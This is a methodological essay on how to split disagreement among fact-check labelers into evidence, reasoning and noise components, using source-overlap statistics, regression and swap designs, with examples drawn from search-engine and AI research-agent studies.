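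The opposite error occurs with long documents. Suppose the university evaluation runs to 60 pages. Lena reads the summary, which gives the small drop in injuries and its margin of error. Omar jumps to a chapter that repeats the small drop and adds that fewer people cycled after 2016. Their overlap on this document is complete if measured by address, but only 0.33 if measured by facts, because they have one of three facts in common.

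To match by facts, researchers can use scrolling records to identify the passages each labeler had on screen, then have two people list the facts in those passages. Labelers' own notes work less well because they contain only what each labeler thought worth writing down.

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, measured the overlap in both citations and facts between runs of an AI research agent, a program that searches the web and writes a report with citations. They ran it ten times on each of 20 questions under various settings. The average cosine overlap was 0.56 for citations and 0.24 for facts (the paper reports variation, which is one minus the overlap, as 0.44 and 0.76). Some of the gap may be an artifact, since a typical report contained around 90 facts but only six or seven citations, and a language model had to decide which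 facts were the same. The agent also chose which facts to include in its report, so they reflect its reasoning as well as its evidence.

### When an expert gives two people different answers

Suppose Petra and another labeler, Jonas, consult the same traffic engineer. The engineer tells Petra that injuries fell by a third. Jonas hears the same figure and also learns that injuries fell in neighboring towns. Petra's and Jonas's sources overlap completely if the study counts the engineer as one source, but not at all if it counts each conversation as a separate source.

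The best solution is to treat the expert like a website and each answer like a page, then match the answers by the facts they contain. Petra and Jonas share one of two facts, so their overlap is 0.5. The same rule works for an AI assistant that gives two people different answers.

If there is no time to break answers into facts, a stricter rule is to count an expert as common only when the expert's answers to the two labelers agree in substance. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (Pykälä and Kaski, 2026) uses a similar rule for AI-written reports. It pairs each name in a report, such as an organization or a product, with the web address cited for it, and counts a pair as common only if both parts match. The median Jaccard index was 0.12 for names alone and 0.0073 for pairs. When the choice of rule makes this much difference, a study should calculate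 its results under both the strict and lenient rules.

### How much trained searchers have had in common

Professionals who start from the same written question can find very different documents. Saracevic and Kantor (1988), in *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. III. Searchers, Searches, and Overlap*, compared searches on 40 questions that people had asked for their own research or work. Five professional searchers worked on each question separately. All five used the same database, had no time limit and could not talk to the person who had asked (Saracevic, Kantor and colleagues, 1988, *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. I. Background and Methodology*). This design removed several common reasons for searchers to find different documents.

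For each pair of searchers, Saracevic and Kantor divided the number of items both had retrieved by the number one searcher had retrieved, then repeated the calculation with the other searcher's number. This gave 20 comparisons per question and 800 in all. The average overlap was 0.27 for search terms and 0.17 for retrieved items. Few pairs were close to the average for items. The overlap in items was 5% or less in 58.6% of comparisons, and complete or nearly complete in about 5%. Reporting only an average would hide a pattern like this.

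Searchers who chose similar terms did not reliably find similar items. Overlap in terms explained only 2.5% of the variation in item overlap. Query logs are therefore a poor substitute for a record of results and pages.

Items that more searchers found were more likely to be useful. The people who had asked the questions judged 47% of items relevant or partly relevant if one searcher had found them, 64% if two had and 73% if three had. But when Saracevic and Kantor counted only relevant and partly relevant items, the average overlap hardly changed, at 0.18, which suggests that searchers with little overlap were not mostly finding the same few important documents.

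These figures come from DIALOG, an online service that predates the web, and cover only the items that the askers judged, about half of those retrieved. Modern search engines may lead people to more of the same sources by ranking the same few results at the top for many different queries. Wührl and colleagues' two annotators, who started from a ready-made query, had an overlap of 0.29, which corresponds to a shared fraction of about 0.45 for sets of equal size. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) summarizes work on UQV100, a collection of crowd workers' own queries for the same information needs, and reports that different workers' queries retrieved substantially different documents.

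### The same query can return different pages

Two labelers who type the same query may see different results. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, ran the same fact-checking task in four batches over several months. A few workers used the statement itself as their query, so the researchers could compare the top ten results each of them got, matching results by website.

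| Similarity of the top ten results | Within a batch | Between batches |
|---|---|---|
| Same website at the same rank | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Websites in common, at any rank | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.72 | 0.49 |

Two people who sent the same query had about six of ten websites in common if they were in the same batch, and about four if they were in different batches. Roitero and colleagues suggest that the search engine may take a user's internet address into account or spread requests over several servers. Matching by website somewhat overstates the overlap, although the researchers found the same pattern with full web addresses.

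Google's results vary too. For *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper about training an AI research agent, researchers sent 100 queries to Google twice. When the two requests were almost simultaneous, an average of 7.67 of the top ten results were the same, 5.64 of them at the same rank. With a week between requests, the averages were 6.01 and 2.93.

Using different search engines can reduce the overlap much further. In *A study of results overlap and uniqueness among major Web search engines*, Spink, Jansen and colleagues (2006) sent 12,570 queries to four search engines. Of all the results on the first pages, including ads, 84.9% came from only one engine and 1.1% from all four. The engines have changed since then, but a study that lets labelers choose their search engine should still record which one each labeler used.

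Two labelers can enter the same query and see different evidence. If a study spreads the sessions for one item over several weeks, changes in the search results will add to the evidence component, even if everyone searches in the same way. Scheduling those sessions on the same day reduces the problem. Saving the results of each query and showing them to anyone who repeats it removes the problem for identical queries.

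### Repeated runs of AI research agents

Researchers can easily test AI agents for overlap in sources by giving them the same prompt many times. Pykälä and Kaski gave Google's Deep Research agent one open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times. A typical report cited 79 addresses. The median Jaccard index between two reports was just over 0.01, or about two shared addresses for reports of that length. New names kept appearing up to the tenth run, so ten searches were far from covering the subject. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) also found little overlap in references after running one prompt three times on each of three research tools, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

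Citation overlap was much higher in Zhai and colleagues' experiment, at 0.56, probably because their questions had definite answers and their search service was designed to return consistent results. An open-ended question can have hundreds of suitable pages, and two good searches may find different ones. Human labelers will probably also overlap less on items with many sources, and this needn't mean that anyone searched carelessly.

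Averages can also mislead for AI systems. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan sent 10,000 queries three times each to Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that summarizes Reddit discussions. For queries from large communities, the median Jaccard index between the sources of two answers was 0.60, but the sources were identical in 41.8% of pairs, and the median among the other pairs was 0.26. For queries from smaller communities, the overall median was 0.43.

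Waiting a day or switching products changes the sources further. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found that the sources AI search engines cited overlapped by 34% to 42% on average from one day to the next. In Tannenbaum's data, the same service's citations on consecutive days overlapped about 42 times as much as different services' citations on the same day. Tannenbaum works for a company that monitors AI citations, and the questions were all about one kind of commercial software, so the exact ratio may not apply elsewhere. Still, if labelers can choose their own AI assistant, that choice may largely determine which sources the assistant offers them.

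### Overlap by chance

Whether an overlap of 0.1 is high or low depends on how many pages people could have found. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports Jaccard values between 0.008 and 0.034 for the websites in three sets of AI search answers. It cautions that showing such values are unusually low would require a statistical model of the overlap expected by chance.

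In the simplest model, labelers pick pages at random from a common pool. If the pool contains U pages and two labelers open m and n of them, they will have m × n / U pages in common on average. The probability of exactly x common pages follows the hypergeometric distribution, which Tannenbaum uses for a baseline:

P(x) = C(m, x) × C(U − m, n − x) / C(U, n)

Suppose 20 labelers research the Harlow Bay claim and open 40 distinct pages between them. Lena opens five and Omar opens four. By chance, they would share an average of 5 × 4 / 40 = 0.5 pages. They share three, and the probability of sharing three or more by chance is 0.4%.

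The pool has to come from many labelers. If it held only the six pages that Lena and Omar opened, any sets of five and four pages would share at least three, and the comparison would be worthless.

Random picking is also unrealistic, because people favor the top results and a prominent press release may appear in almost every evidence set. Goyal and colleagues avoid this assumption by comparing the answers to different queries from the same community. For large communities, the median overlap between these answers was 0.00 for individual posts and 0.08 for the communities the posts came from, compared with 0.60 and 0.75 when the query was the same. In a labeling study, researchers could compare one person's pages on the Harlow Bay claim with another person's pages on a speed limit in a different town. This baseline matters especially when matching by website, because the same few websites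 cover many items.

Researchers can then express overlap relative to chance as (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). For the communities on Reddit, this gives (0.75 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 0.73. The corrected figure helps show whether researching the same item led people to the same sources. Estimates of the evidence component should still use the raw overlap, because a page that two labelers both found by chance can affect both labels.

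## Estimating the split from the logs alone

Researchers who have logged their labeling sessions can make a first estimate of the evidence component without collecting more labels. Some pairs of labelers will have read nearly the same pages, and others will have read none of the same pages. If pairs with more pages in common disagree less, the size of the drop suggests how much of the disagreement comes from differences in evidence.

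### The overlap regression

For every pair of labelers on each item, the researchers calculate half the squared difference between the labels and the shared fraction s of the evidence sets. They regress the first number on s, with a separate intercept for each item, and extend the fitted line to s = 1, where both labelers would have read the same pages. The line's height there estimates the disagreement that would remain if the labelers had identical evidence. The drop from s = 0 to s = 1 estimates V_E.

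Ines, Marek, Ruth and Tomas make six pairs. Marek opened only one page and the others opened two, so the table gives the cosine overlap for each pair. We can use this overlap as s if the effects of evidence vary as much for small sets of pages as for large ones.

| Pair | Labels | Half the squared difference | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Marek | 74 and 46 | 392 | 0 |
| Ines and Ruth | 74 and 55 | 180.5 | 0 |
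| Ines and Tomas | 74 and 33 | 840.5 | 0 |
| Marek and Ruth | 46 and 55 | 40.5 | 0.71 |
| Marek and Tomas | 46 and 33 | 84.5 | 0.71 |
| Ruth and Tomas | 55 and 33 | 242 | 1 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of −375 and reaches 72 at full overlap. The estimates are therefore 375 for the evidence component and 72 for everything else, while the true values invented for this example are 160 and 240. Six pairs on one item are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the steps are the same for a thousand items.

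To see why the slope should equal −V_E, suppose that each labeler opens n pages and that each page moves the label by an independent random amount with variance v, no matter who reads it. The evidence effect is the sum of these amounts, so V_E = n × v. Two labelers have s × n pages in common, which move both labels equally and cancel. Each labeler also has (1 − s) × n pages that the other did not read, so the difference between their evidence effects has a variance of 2(1 − s)V_E. Half of that is (1 − s)V_E. The labeler effects, interactions and noise are independent between the two people whatever they read, so they contribute their full variances:

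D(s) = V_R + V_ER + V_N + (1 − s)V_E

D(s) is the expected disagreement between two labelers with shared fraction s. With the invented values, it is 400 at s = 0, 320 at s = 0.5 and 240 at s = 1. The regression cannot divide the 240 further, because that requires the same person to judge the same evidence twice.

The regression needs an intercept for each item because a claim with hundreds of relevant pages tends to produce little overlap in sources and may also be harder to judge. With these intercepts, the regression compares only pairs of labelers who judged the same item. An item needs at least three labelers to contribute, since two labelers make only one pair.

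To find the height of the average line at s = 1, researchers can start from the average pair:

D(1) = average disagreement + slope × (1 − average overlap)

If pairs share a fifth of their pages on average and their average disagreement is 368, a slope of −160 gives an estimate for D(1) of 368 − 160 × 0.8 = 240. Giving these labelers identical evidence would therefore cut their disagreement by 128, which is less than 160 because they already share some pages. Because the estimate extrapolates so far, a standard error of 50 in the slope adds 0.8 × 50 = 40 points of uncertainty to it.

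Geneticists use the same regression to estimate how much of the variation in a trait is genetic. In *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability from Genome-Wide Identity-by-Descent Sharing between Full Siblings*, Visscher, Medland and colleagues (2006) regress the squared difference between two siblings' trait values on the fraction of the genome that the siblings share. The slope is minus twice the genetic variance because they do not halve the squared difference.

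### How the overlap measure can distort the slope

D falls linearly with the shared fraction s, but not with the Jaccard index J. The invented values give D = 240 + 160 × (1 − J) / (1 + J), which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose every pair in a study has a Jaccard index between 0 and 0.2. D falls from 400 to 347 over that range, and a straight line through those two points reaches 133 at J = 1. The researchers would assign 267 to evidence instead of the true 160. Converting J to s before fitting the line avoids this mistake.

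Missed matches have a similar effect. If the software overlooks reprints and finds only half the true overlap for every pair, two labelers with a recorded fraction of 0.5 have actually read all the same material. Their expected disagreement is 240, so the slope doubles to −320. Random errors, which overstate the overlap for some pairs and understate it for others, flatten the line and make evidence look less important than it is.

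### Why pairs are not independent observations

Ten labelers make 45 pairs but give only ten labels. In the table above, Ines belongs to all three pairs that have no overlap. If she had answered 64 instead of 74, a change that residual noise could easily produce, the slope would have been −90 instead of −375. Standard regression software would treat her three pairs as independent and report far too small a standard error.

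Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, provide a correction. For a regression with a single slope, after subtracting each item's averages from the overlaps and disagreements, it is:

SE² = Σ x_d × x_d′ × e_d × e_d′ / (Σ x_d²)²

Here x_d is the overlap of pair d minus the item's average, and e_d is the pair's distance from the fitted line. The sum in the numerator runs over every two pairs that share a labeler, including each pair with itself. A formula that treats pairs as independent keeps only the products of each pair with itself. In simulations with 20 to 150 units, which correspond to labelers here, Aronow and colleagues found that such formulas grossly understated the uncertainty. Their own formula was quite reliable with about 50 to 100 units or more.

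The correction assumes that pairs of labelers with no member in common are independent, but this can be false when labelers research their answers. Suppose Petra, like Ines, reads the press release. Petra's disagreement with Tomas and Ines's disagreement with Marek then both depend on how persuasive the press release is.

Researchers can deal with this by resampling whole items. They draw items at random with replacement, keeping all the labels for each item together, then fit the line again and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the slopes gives the standard error. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) resample whole questions this way in *Search Shapes Conclusions* to calculate confidence intervals for experiments with AI research agents. Resampling items does not account for the same labeler judging many of them. When that happens, it is safer to calculate a second standard error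 by resampling labelers and report the larger of the two.

Even with the right formula, the estimate needs a lot of data. If labels follow a normal distribution, half the squared difference between two labels has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean, so a single pair gives a very noisy estimate. If the average disagreement is 368 and the shared fraction has a standard deviation of 0.25, it takes about 2,700 independent pairs to estimate the slope with a standard error of 40. With a quarter as many pairs, the standard error is 80, which is barely small enough to distinguish an evidence component of 160 from zero.

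### When like-minded people find the same pages

A large sample does not help if the people who read the same pages also think alike. Suppose the labelers belong to two equally large camps of like-minded people. Pairs from the same camp type similar queries and share half of their sources, while pairs from different camps share none. The other values are the same as before, and V_R still averages 120 over all pairs.

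| | Like-minded pairs | Unlike-minded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fraction | 0.5 | 0 |
| V_R | 60 | 180 |
| V_ER + V_N | 120 | 120 |
| (1 − s)V_E | 80 | 160 |
| Disagreement, D | 260 | 460 |

Disagreement falls by 200 as the shared fraction rises from 0 to 0.5, so the fitted line has a slope of −400 and reaches 60 at s = 1. The researchers would assign 400 to evidence and 60 to everything else, but the true figures are 160 and 240. The line falls too steeply because pairs that share more pages also reason more alike.

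A researcher who had collected some repeat judgments would notice a problem here, because the estimate of 60 is below the residual noise of 80. That would mean two different people agree with each other better than one person agrees with themselves. Milder confounding would give a plausible estimate and no such warning.

Real searches can produce this pattern. In Aslett and colleagues' experiment, the people who pasted headlines into the search box may have seen many of the same pages and also judged them similarly. The bias can also go the other way. If hurried labelers all open the top result and then answer carelessly, they will share much of their evidence and still disagree widely, which flattens the line.

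### How reasoning steers the search

The camps in this example search differently from the start. A further difficulty is that, during each session, labelers decide what to look for next based on what they have just read. Ines, for example, took the wording of her second query from the press release, while a more suspicious person might have searched for injuries in neighboring towns. Every page after the first depends partly on how the labeler judged the earlier ones, so the evidence set is partly a product of reasoning.

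Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly this happens in a publicly available AI research agent. They did pairs of runs on 36 tasks, each with a fixed collection of documents for and against a claim. The search tool ranked supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. Both runs began with the same query and used the same random numbers, so only the ranking could make them diverge. By the fourth search, 63.9% of the pairs had different queries and 75.0% had selected different sequences of documents. People also choose new queries after reading something, though they may react more or less strongly than this agent.

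There are two defensible ways to classify these choices. Suppose 100 of the 160 in V_E comes from labelers' decisions about queries, pages and when to stop, and the other 60 from what the search engine happened to return.

One option is to count the choices as evidence, which makes the evidence component the full 160, or 40% of the total variance of 400. This component estimates how much disagreement would disappear if people who now share no pages all received the same ones, regardless of why their pages differed. It is the figure to use when deciding whether to pool labelers' sources, and V_E refers to it throughout the worked examples.

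The other option is to count the labelers' choices as reasoning. Evidence then accounts for 60, or 15%, and reasoning for 120 + 100 = 220, or 55%. This split estimates how much disagreement comes from the labelers themselves, including their search habits, so it is more useful for deciding whether to train them to search better. If their choices also lean in the same direction as their opinions, the covariance counts as reasoning too.

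A study should choose one of these definitions before looking at the results, because the same data could support a headline figure of 40% or 15%. Ordinary logs are not enough to divide the 160 into 100 and 60, because that requires knowing what each labeler would have done after seeing different results.

Even much richer logs have limits. Xiao and colleagues recorded the probability with which the agent selected each document, then used these probabilities to correct for selective reading and estimate what the whole collection supported. Before they adjust it to reduce its variance, the corrected estimate has the same average under any search strategy that could reach every document. This makes it useful for judging the collection, but the difference between two corrected estimates can't show how much the strategy changed what the agent read.

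The researchers checked this with 4,800 runs in which they replaced the agent's selection of documents with random selection, its stopping rule with a fixed number of rounds, or both. The directly measured effects of selection correlated only weakly with the differences between corrected estimates, with rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.27 for the two models. The researchers therefore had to change the search decisions to learn their effects. Estimating these effects from logs is harder still for human labelers, because their selection probabilities are unavailable.

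### Partial remedies

Labelers' first guesses can help identify like-minded pairs. The researchers add half the squared difference between the two guesses to the regression as a control. This works only if some like-minded pairs read different pages. In the example with two camps, a like-minded pair would have a disagreement of 340 with no pages in common, compared with 260 for like-minded pairs who share half their pages, which gives the correct slope of −160.

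First guesses are noisy, so controlling for them removes only part of the bias. They also show what a labeler thinks about the claim, not which sources the labeler trusts. Two labelers who both start at 60 may still disagree about whether to believe a town's press office. Controlling for estimates from later in the session, which are closer to the final label, would remove some of the effect the study is trying to measure, because those estimates already include the effect of the first pages.

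If the same people judge many items, researchers can compare each pair of labelers with itself across items. Suppose Ines and Marek both judge 40 claims. A separate intercept for their pair removes any constant difference between them, so the slope depends on whether they disagree less on claims for which they had more pages in common. The intercept doesn't remove a leaning that applies only to some topics. Few studies have the data for this comparison.

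Researchers might also compare only labelers from the same camp, but this can change what the slope measures. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Chen, 2024) describes a similar problem in genetics, where a gene's effect reverses between highland and lowland families. A regression on sibling pairs detects the gene because siblings grow up in the same place. A study of unrelated people from both places finds nothing because the opposite effects cancel. Similarly, if everyone in a camp reacts to each page the same way, the pages they share cancel the interaction as well as the evidence effect. The slope within camps would then be −(V_E + V_ER), or −200, instead of −160.

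The strongest of these remedies is to randomize the order of the search results. For each item, the researchers show half of the labelers one order and the other half a different one. Pairs who see the same order will tend to open more of the same pages, for a reason unrelated to their opinions. Suppose same-order pairs share 0.5 of their pages on average and have a disagreement of 320, while different-order pairs share 0.2 and have a disagreement of 368. Dividing the difference in disagreement by the difference in overlap gives 48 / 0.3 = 160, the correct evidence component.

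This calculation assumes that the ordering affects labels only through the pages people read, so a striking title could distort the result if it influences labelers who don't open the page. The result also applies mainly to pages that move up or down in the list, and much less to pages that labelers would find under either ordering.

Order had a large effect on the AI agent: swapping the ranking changed the average direction of the first two documents it read by 0.58, on a scale from −1 (fully opposing) to 1 (fully supporting). Search results also vary somewhat on their own, as the repeated Google queries in *DR Tulu* showed, but this variation allows a clean comparison only between labelers who type the same query at about the same time.

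Genetic studies can use randomization that occurs naturally. According to *How to estimate heritability*, a guide for epidemiologists, siblings share half of their genome on average, and the variation around that half comes from random events at conception that are roughly independent of most environmental effects. The shared fraction varies little, so estimates based on it are imprecise. It ranged only from 0.37 to 0.62 across the sibling pairs that Visscher and colleagues genotyped. From 3,375 of those pairs, they estimated that genes accounted for 80% of the variation in height, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 85%. The standard errors in *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs* were still large with almost 20,000 pairs.

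Randomized search results can produce larger differences in overlap, but even with average overlaps of 0.5 and 0.2, estimating V_E with a standard error of 80 takes about 1,650 independent pairs. A swap design, which gives labelers complete evidence sets collected by other people, breaks the link between labeler and evidence more directly.

### The partial information framework

The overlap regression allows for differences in both evidence and reasoning. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) presents a model in which all disagreement comes from differences in information. This partial information framework assumes that everyone uses the same probability model and gives calibrated forecasts, so events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. Two people who use the same information must then give the same forecast.

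The main version of the model treats information as a pool of tiny pieces, each of which counts for or against an event. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster adds up the pieces in their own part of the pool and turns the sum into a probability. If every forecaster uses a fraction δ of the pool, and any two share a fraction λ of their pieces, half the mean squared difference between their sums is δ(1 − λ). This is the formula for D(s) with V_E = δ, s = λ and the other three variances set to zero.

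Satopää and colleagues use a coin example to show why forecasts alone do not reveal how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Both correctly put the probability of the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but a log of what each person saw would show whether they saw the same flip.

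Logs can therefore improve how a study combines labels. When forecasters have little information in common, the model puts the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1 than a simple average would. When they have the same information, a simple average is enough.

This framework is hard to use for explaining disagreement because "information" means what people use, not what they have available. Ruth and Tomas read the same two sources and gave different answers, so the model would treat them as having used different information. Most of what the overlap regression attributes to reasoning would count as information here. A follow-up paper, *Partial Information Framework* (2015), even applies the model to people who judged the same pictures. The model produced better combined forecasts than methods that treat disagreement as measurement error, which is a good reason to use it for combining forecasts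 but does not establish why two people differ.

With enough forecasts per person, researchers could use the model to estimate from two people's forecasts how much information they share, and compare that estimate with the overlap in their logs. If the two opened nearly all the same pages but the estimate is low, they probably used the pages differently.

The model in *Bias, Information, Noise* also allows for systematic error and random noise. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied it to language models trained to forecast with different scoring rules. Training with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of a forecast, improved the forecasts mainly by adding information. Training with a logarithmic score gave a comparatively large improvement from noise reduction. This method needs known outcomes. It also counts anything in a forecast that tracks the outcome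 as information, so it can't distinguish finding better pages from making better use of the same ones.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists who study judgment often start from the opposite simplification, in which everyone has the same evidence. Two judges rate the same set of cases, and the researchers record the facts, or cues, that describe each case. They then fit a regression for each judge that predicts the ratings from the cues. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give the resulting equation for the correlation between the two judges' ratings:

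r = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²)

R₁ and R₂ measure how closely each judge's ratings follow that judge's own fitted rule. G is the correlation between the two rules' predictions, so it measures how similar the rules are. C is the correlation between the parts of the ratings that the rules fail to predict, and researchers often assume it is zero.

Suppose two judges have identical rules (G = 1) but apply them inconsistently (R₁ = R₂ = 0.7). Their ratings correlate at 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Two other judges have different rules (G = 0.5) but apply them almost perfectly (R₁ = R₂ = 0.99), and their ratings also correlate at 0.49. Dhami and Olsson call the first case false disagreement, because the judges have the same rules and their ratings differ only because they apply them inconsistently.

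The inconsistency in real judgments can be large. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study in which 16 insurance managers made hiring judgments about 200 profiles with 66 cues each. The managers' values of R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If C is zero, the judgments of two managers with identical rules would correlate at only 0.20 if both had an R of 0.45, and at 0.49 if both had an R of 0.70.

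A shared rule may not improve agreement at first. In experiments that Dhami and Olsson review, pairs of people had to reach joint judgments after learning different rules. Their rules became more similar, but they abandoned the old ones faster than they learned to apply new ones, and the resulting inconsistency offset much of the gain. People running a labeling study should therefore give labelers some practice before deciding that a new instruction has failed.

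The main problem with using the equation for researched labels is that labelers do not see the same cues. Doherty and colleagues suggest 1 − R² as an estimate of how much a judge's ratings vary from occasion to occasion. If the researchers recorded only facts about the claims and not what each labeler read, 1 − R² would also include differences in evidence.

With logs, researchers can include the evidence as cues. For each session, they might record how many independent studies the labeler read, whether those studies supported the claim and whether any had a comparison group. They could then fit a rule for each labeler and apply Ines's rule to the pages that Marek read. They can estimate the effect of reasoning by comparing the two labelers' rules on the same pages, and the effect of evidence by comparing one rule's results on the two sets of pages. These estimates are least reliable for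 kinds of sources that a labeler rarely opens, because there is little data on how that person reacts to them.

It also requires many labels from each person. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) used thousands of court decisions to fit rules for 21 judges. For most judges, a decision tree with at most five yes-or-no steps to a decision matched the judge's decisions with 75% to 100% accuracy. The 2018 study had far too few judgments per person to fit such rules.

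Asking labelers how they weigh their sources would take much less data, but people often describe their own rules badly. Doherty and colleagues report a study of university salaries in which 40 volunteers assigned salaries to faculty profiles and stated how much weight they gave to each fact. For all 40, the weights from the fitted rule predicted further salary decisions better than the weights they had stated.

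## Giving different labelers the same evidence

In a swap design, labelers judge items using dossiers that other people collected. Researchers assign the dossiers at random, so a labeler's opinions can't affect the evidence they receive. Someone as trusting as Ines may get Marek's university evaluation, and someone as strict as Tomas may get the town's press release. These combinations are rare when people search for themselves, so ordinary logs contain few examples of them.

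### Running the experiment

A group of collectors researches each item in the usual way while software records their sessions and saves the pages. Each item needs at least two dossiers, and extra dossiers often help more than extra readers. Two searches can be unusually similar or different by chance, so with two dossiers for each of 50 items, the estimate of V_E would have a standard error of about 32 even with an unlimited number of readers. Four dossiers per item would reduce the standard error to about 18.

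The researchers then remove everything that reveals what the collector concluded, including the label, running estimates, notes, highlights and reasons for dismissing sources. They should keep pages that the collector read and rejected. If Marek dismisses the press release as propaganda and the researchers leave it out, the next labeler would get a dossier that Marek's reasoning has already filtered. They include full transcripts of conversations with experts and AI assistants, because a summary would contain the collector's interpretation.

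Queries can reveal the collector's opinion too. Ines's second query, "harlow bay cyclist injuries fell by a third", suggests she had accepted the press release's figure. The safest approach is to leave queries out and shuffle the pages.

Next, the researchers assign the dossiers to readers at random within each item, except that nobody gets an item they have already researched. Collectors and readers should come from the same pool of people, with roles assigned at random. Some readers later judge another dossier on the same item, and some judge the same dossier again.

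Readers label the item using the collectors' scale and instructions, but are not allowed to search. The software should still log which pages they open, because two people who receive the same five pages have not seen the same evidence if one stops after the first.

### Solving for the components

These labels allow four comparisons. As before, disagreement is half the mean squared difference between two labels on the same item.

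| Labelers | Dossiers | Variances that remain | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | V_E + V_R + V_ER + V_N | 400 |
| Different | Same | V_R + V_ER + V_N | 240 |
| Same | Different | V_E + V_ER + V_N | 280 |
| Same | Same | V_N | 80 |

The interaction belongs to a particular combination of person and dossier, so it changes if either of them changes. It cancels only when the same person rereads the same dossier. The four results give the four components:

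V_N = 80

V_E = 400 − 240 = 160

V_R = 400 − 280 = 120

V_ER = 240 + 280 − 400 − 80 = 40

A swap design needs far fewer pairs of labels than the overlap regression, because it compares complete overlap with ordinary overlap instead of extrapolating a regression line. If every pair is independent and uses its own dossiers, about 270 pairs with different dossiers and 270 with the same dossier give V_E a standard error of 40. The regression needed about 2,700 pairs to reach the same standard error. The interaction is much harder to estimate because it combines four noisy averages. With 270 pairs for each of the four comparisons, its standard error is 47, more than its true value of 40.

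When one person judges an item twice, memory can distort the comparison. Someone who read Marek's dossier in May may still remember the neighboring towns when judging Ines's dossier in June, which makes the two labels too similar. Suppose this lowers the disagreement for one person with different dossiers from 280 to 230. The estimated reasoning component would then rise from 120 to 170, and the estimated interaction would be −10. A variance can't be negative, so this result should alert the researchers. Memory doesn't affect the estimate of V_E if both 400 and 240 come from each reader's first judgment of an item, so a study that needs only V_E can skip the repeat judgments.

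### Why the evidence share can be 40% or 50%

If different people receive different dossiers, their disagreement is 400. If they receive the same dossier, it falls to 240, so evidence seems to account for 40% of the total. But if one person receives a different dossier instead of rereading the old one, disagreement rises from 80 to 280, an increase equal to 50% of the total.

The two figures differ because of the interaction between reader and evidence. A press release might move a trusting reader by 25 points and a skeptical one by 5, even though both react the same way to the university evaluation. The 40% figure excludes this difference because it remains when both readers are given the press release. The 50% figure includes it because giving one reader a new dossier changes that reader's personal reaction as well as the evidence.

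The same choice affects the reasoning share, which is 30% without the interaction and 40% with it. Researchers who report the higher figure for both evidence and reasoning, and add 20% for residual noise, will get a total of 110%. Reporting the interaction separately is clearer. If a study needs a single figure for evidence, 40% is the right one for deciding whether to give everyone the same sources, while 50% describes how much one person's label depends on which search results they happened to see.

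### When people find evidence that suits them

The collectors also labeled the items after their own searches, so the researchers can compare those labels with the readers'. Suppose the collectors' disagreement is 440 instead of 400. The dossiers are the same and both groups come from the same pool, but each collector chose their own evidence, which may match their opinions.

The extra 40 is twice the covariance between the evidence effect and the labeler effect, so the covariance is 20. Dividing it by √(160 × 120) gives a correlation of 0.14. Even a weak tendency for labelers to find evidence that fits their views can therefore add a tenth to the disagreement. The difference could also be negative, for example if people who doubt a claim try especially hard to find support for it.

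Researchers who skip the random assignment and compare people's own searches directly with one shared dossier would see disagreement fall from 440 to 240. That drop of 200 combines the evidence component, V_E, which is 160, with the 40 from the match between people and evidence. It is the right estimate of the effect of replacing people's own searches with a shared dossier, but it overstates V_E by 40.

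Another possible explanation for the extra 40 is that people judge a page differently when they find it themselves than when someone hands it to them. Collectors might be proud of a page that was hard to find, or give too much weight to the last one they opened.

### Experiments that pass on one person's evidence to another

Psychologists have tested whether finding information yourself changes how you use it with yoked experiments, in which one participant receives exactly the information that another gathered. Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008), in *Biased samples not mode of presentation*, used this method with 240 people who chose between simple gambles in 12 pairs. Some read the true odds and payoffs. Others sampled the gambles by observing repeated plays. Four yoked groups received the same information as the samplers, either as a description or as a series of outcomes to watch.

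Compared with people who read a gamble's odds, people who sample it usually choose as if rare outcomes mattered less, partly because they often have different evidence. If a gamble pays a prize 10% of the time, someone who samples it seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize. According to a table in *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities* (Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig, 2010), samplers' choices in Rakow and colleagues' experiment differed by an average of 24 percentage points from those of people who had read the true odds. The difference was only 5 or 6 points when the descriptions gave the outcomes that the samplers had seen.

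Most of the gap therefore came from the evidence. However, Rakow and colleagues found that people gave extra weight to recent outcomes only if they had done the sampling themselves. A labeler who finds the university evaluation at the end of a search might likewise rely on it more than one who reads it in a dossier.

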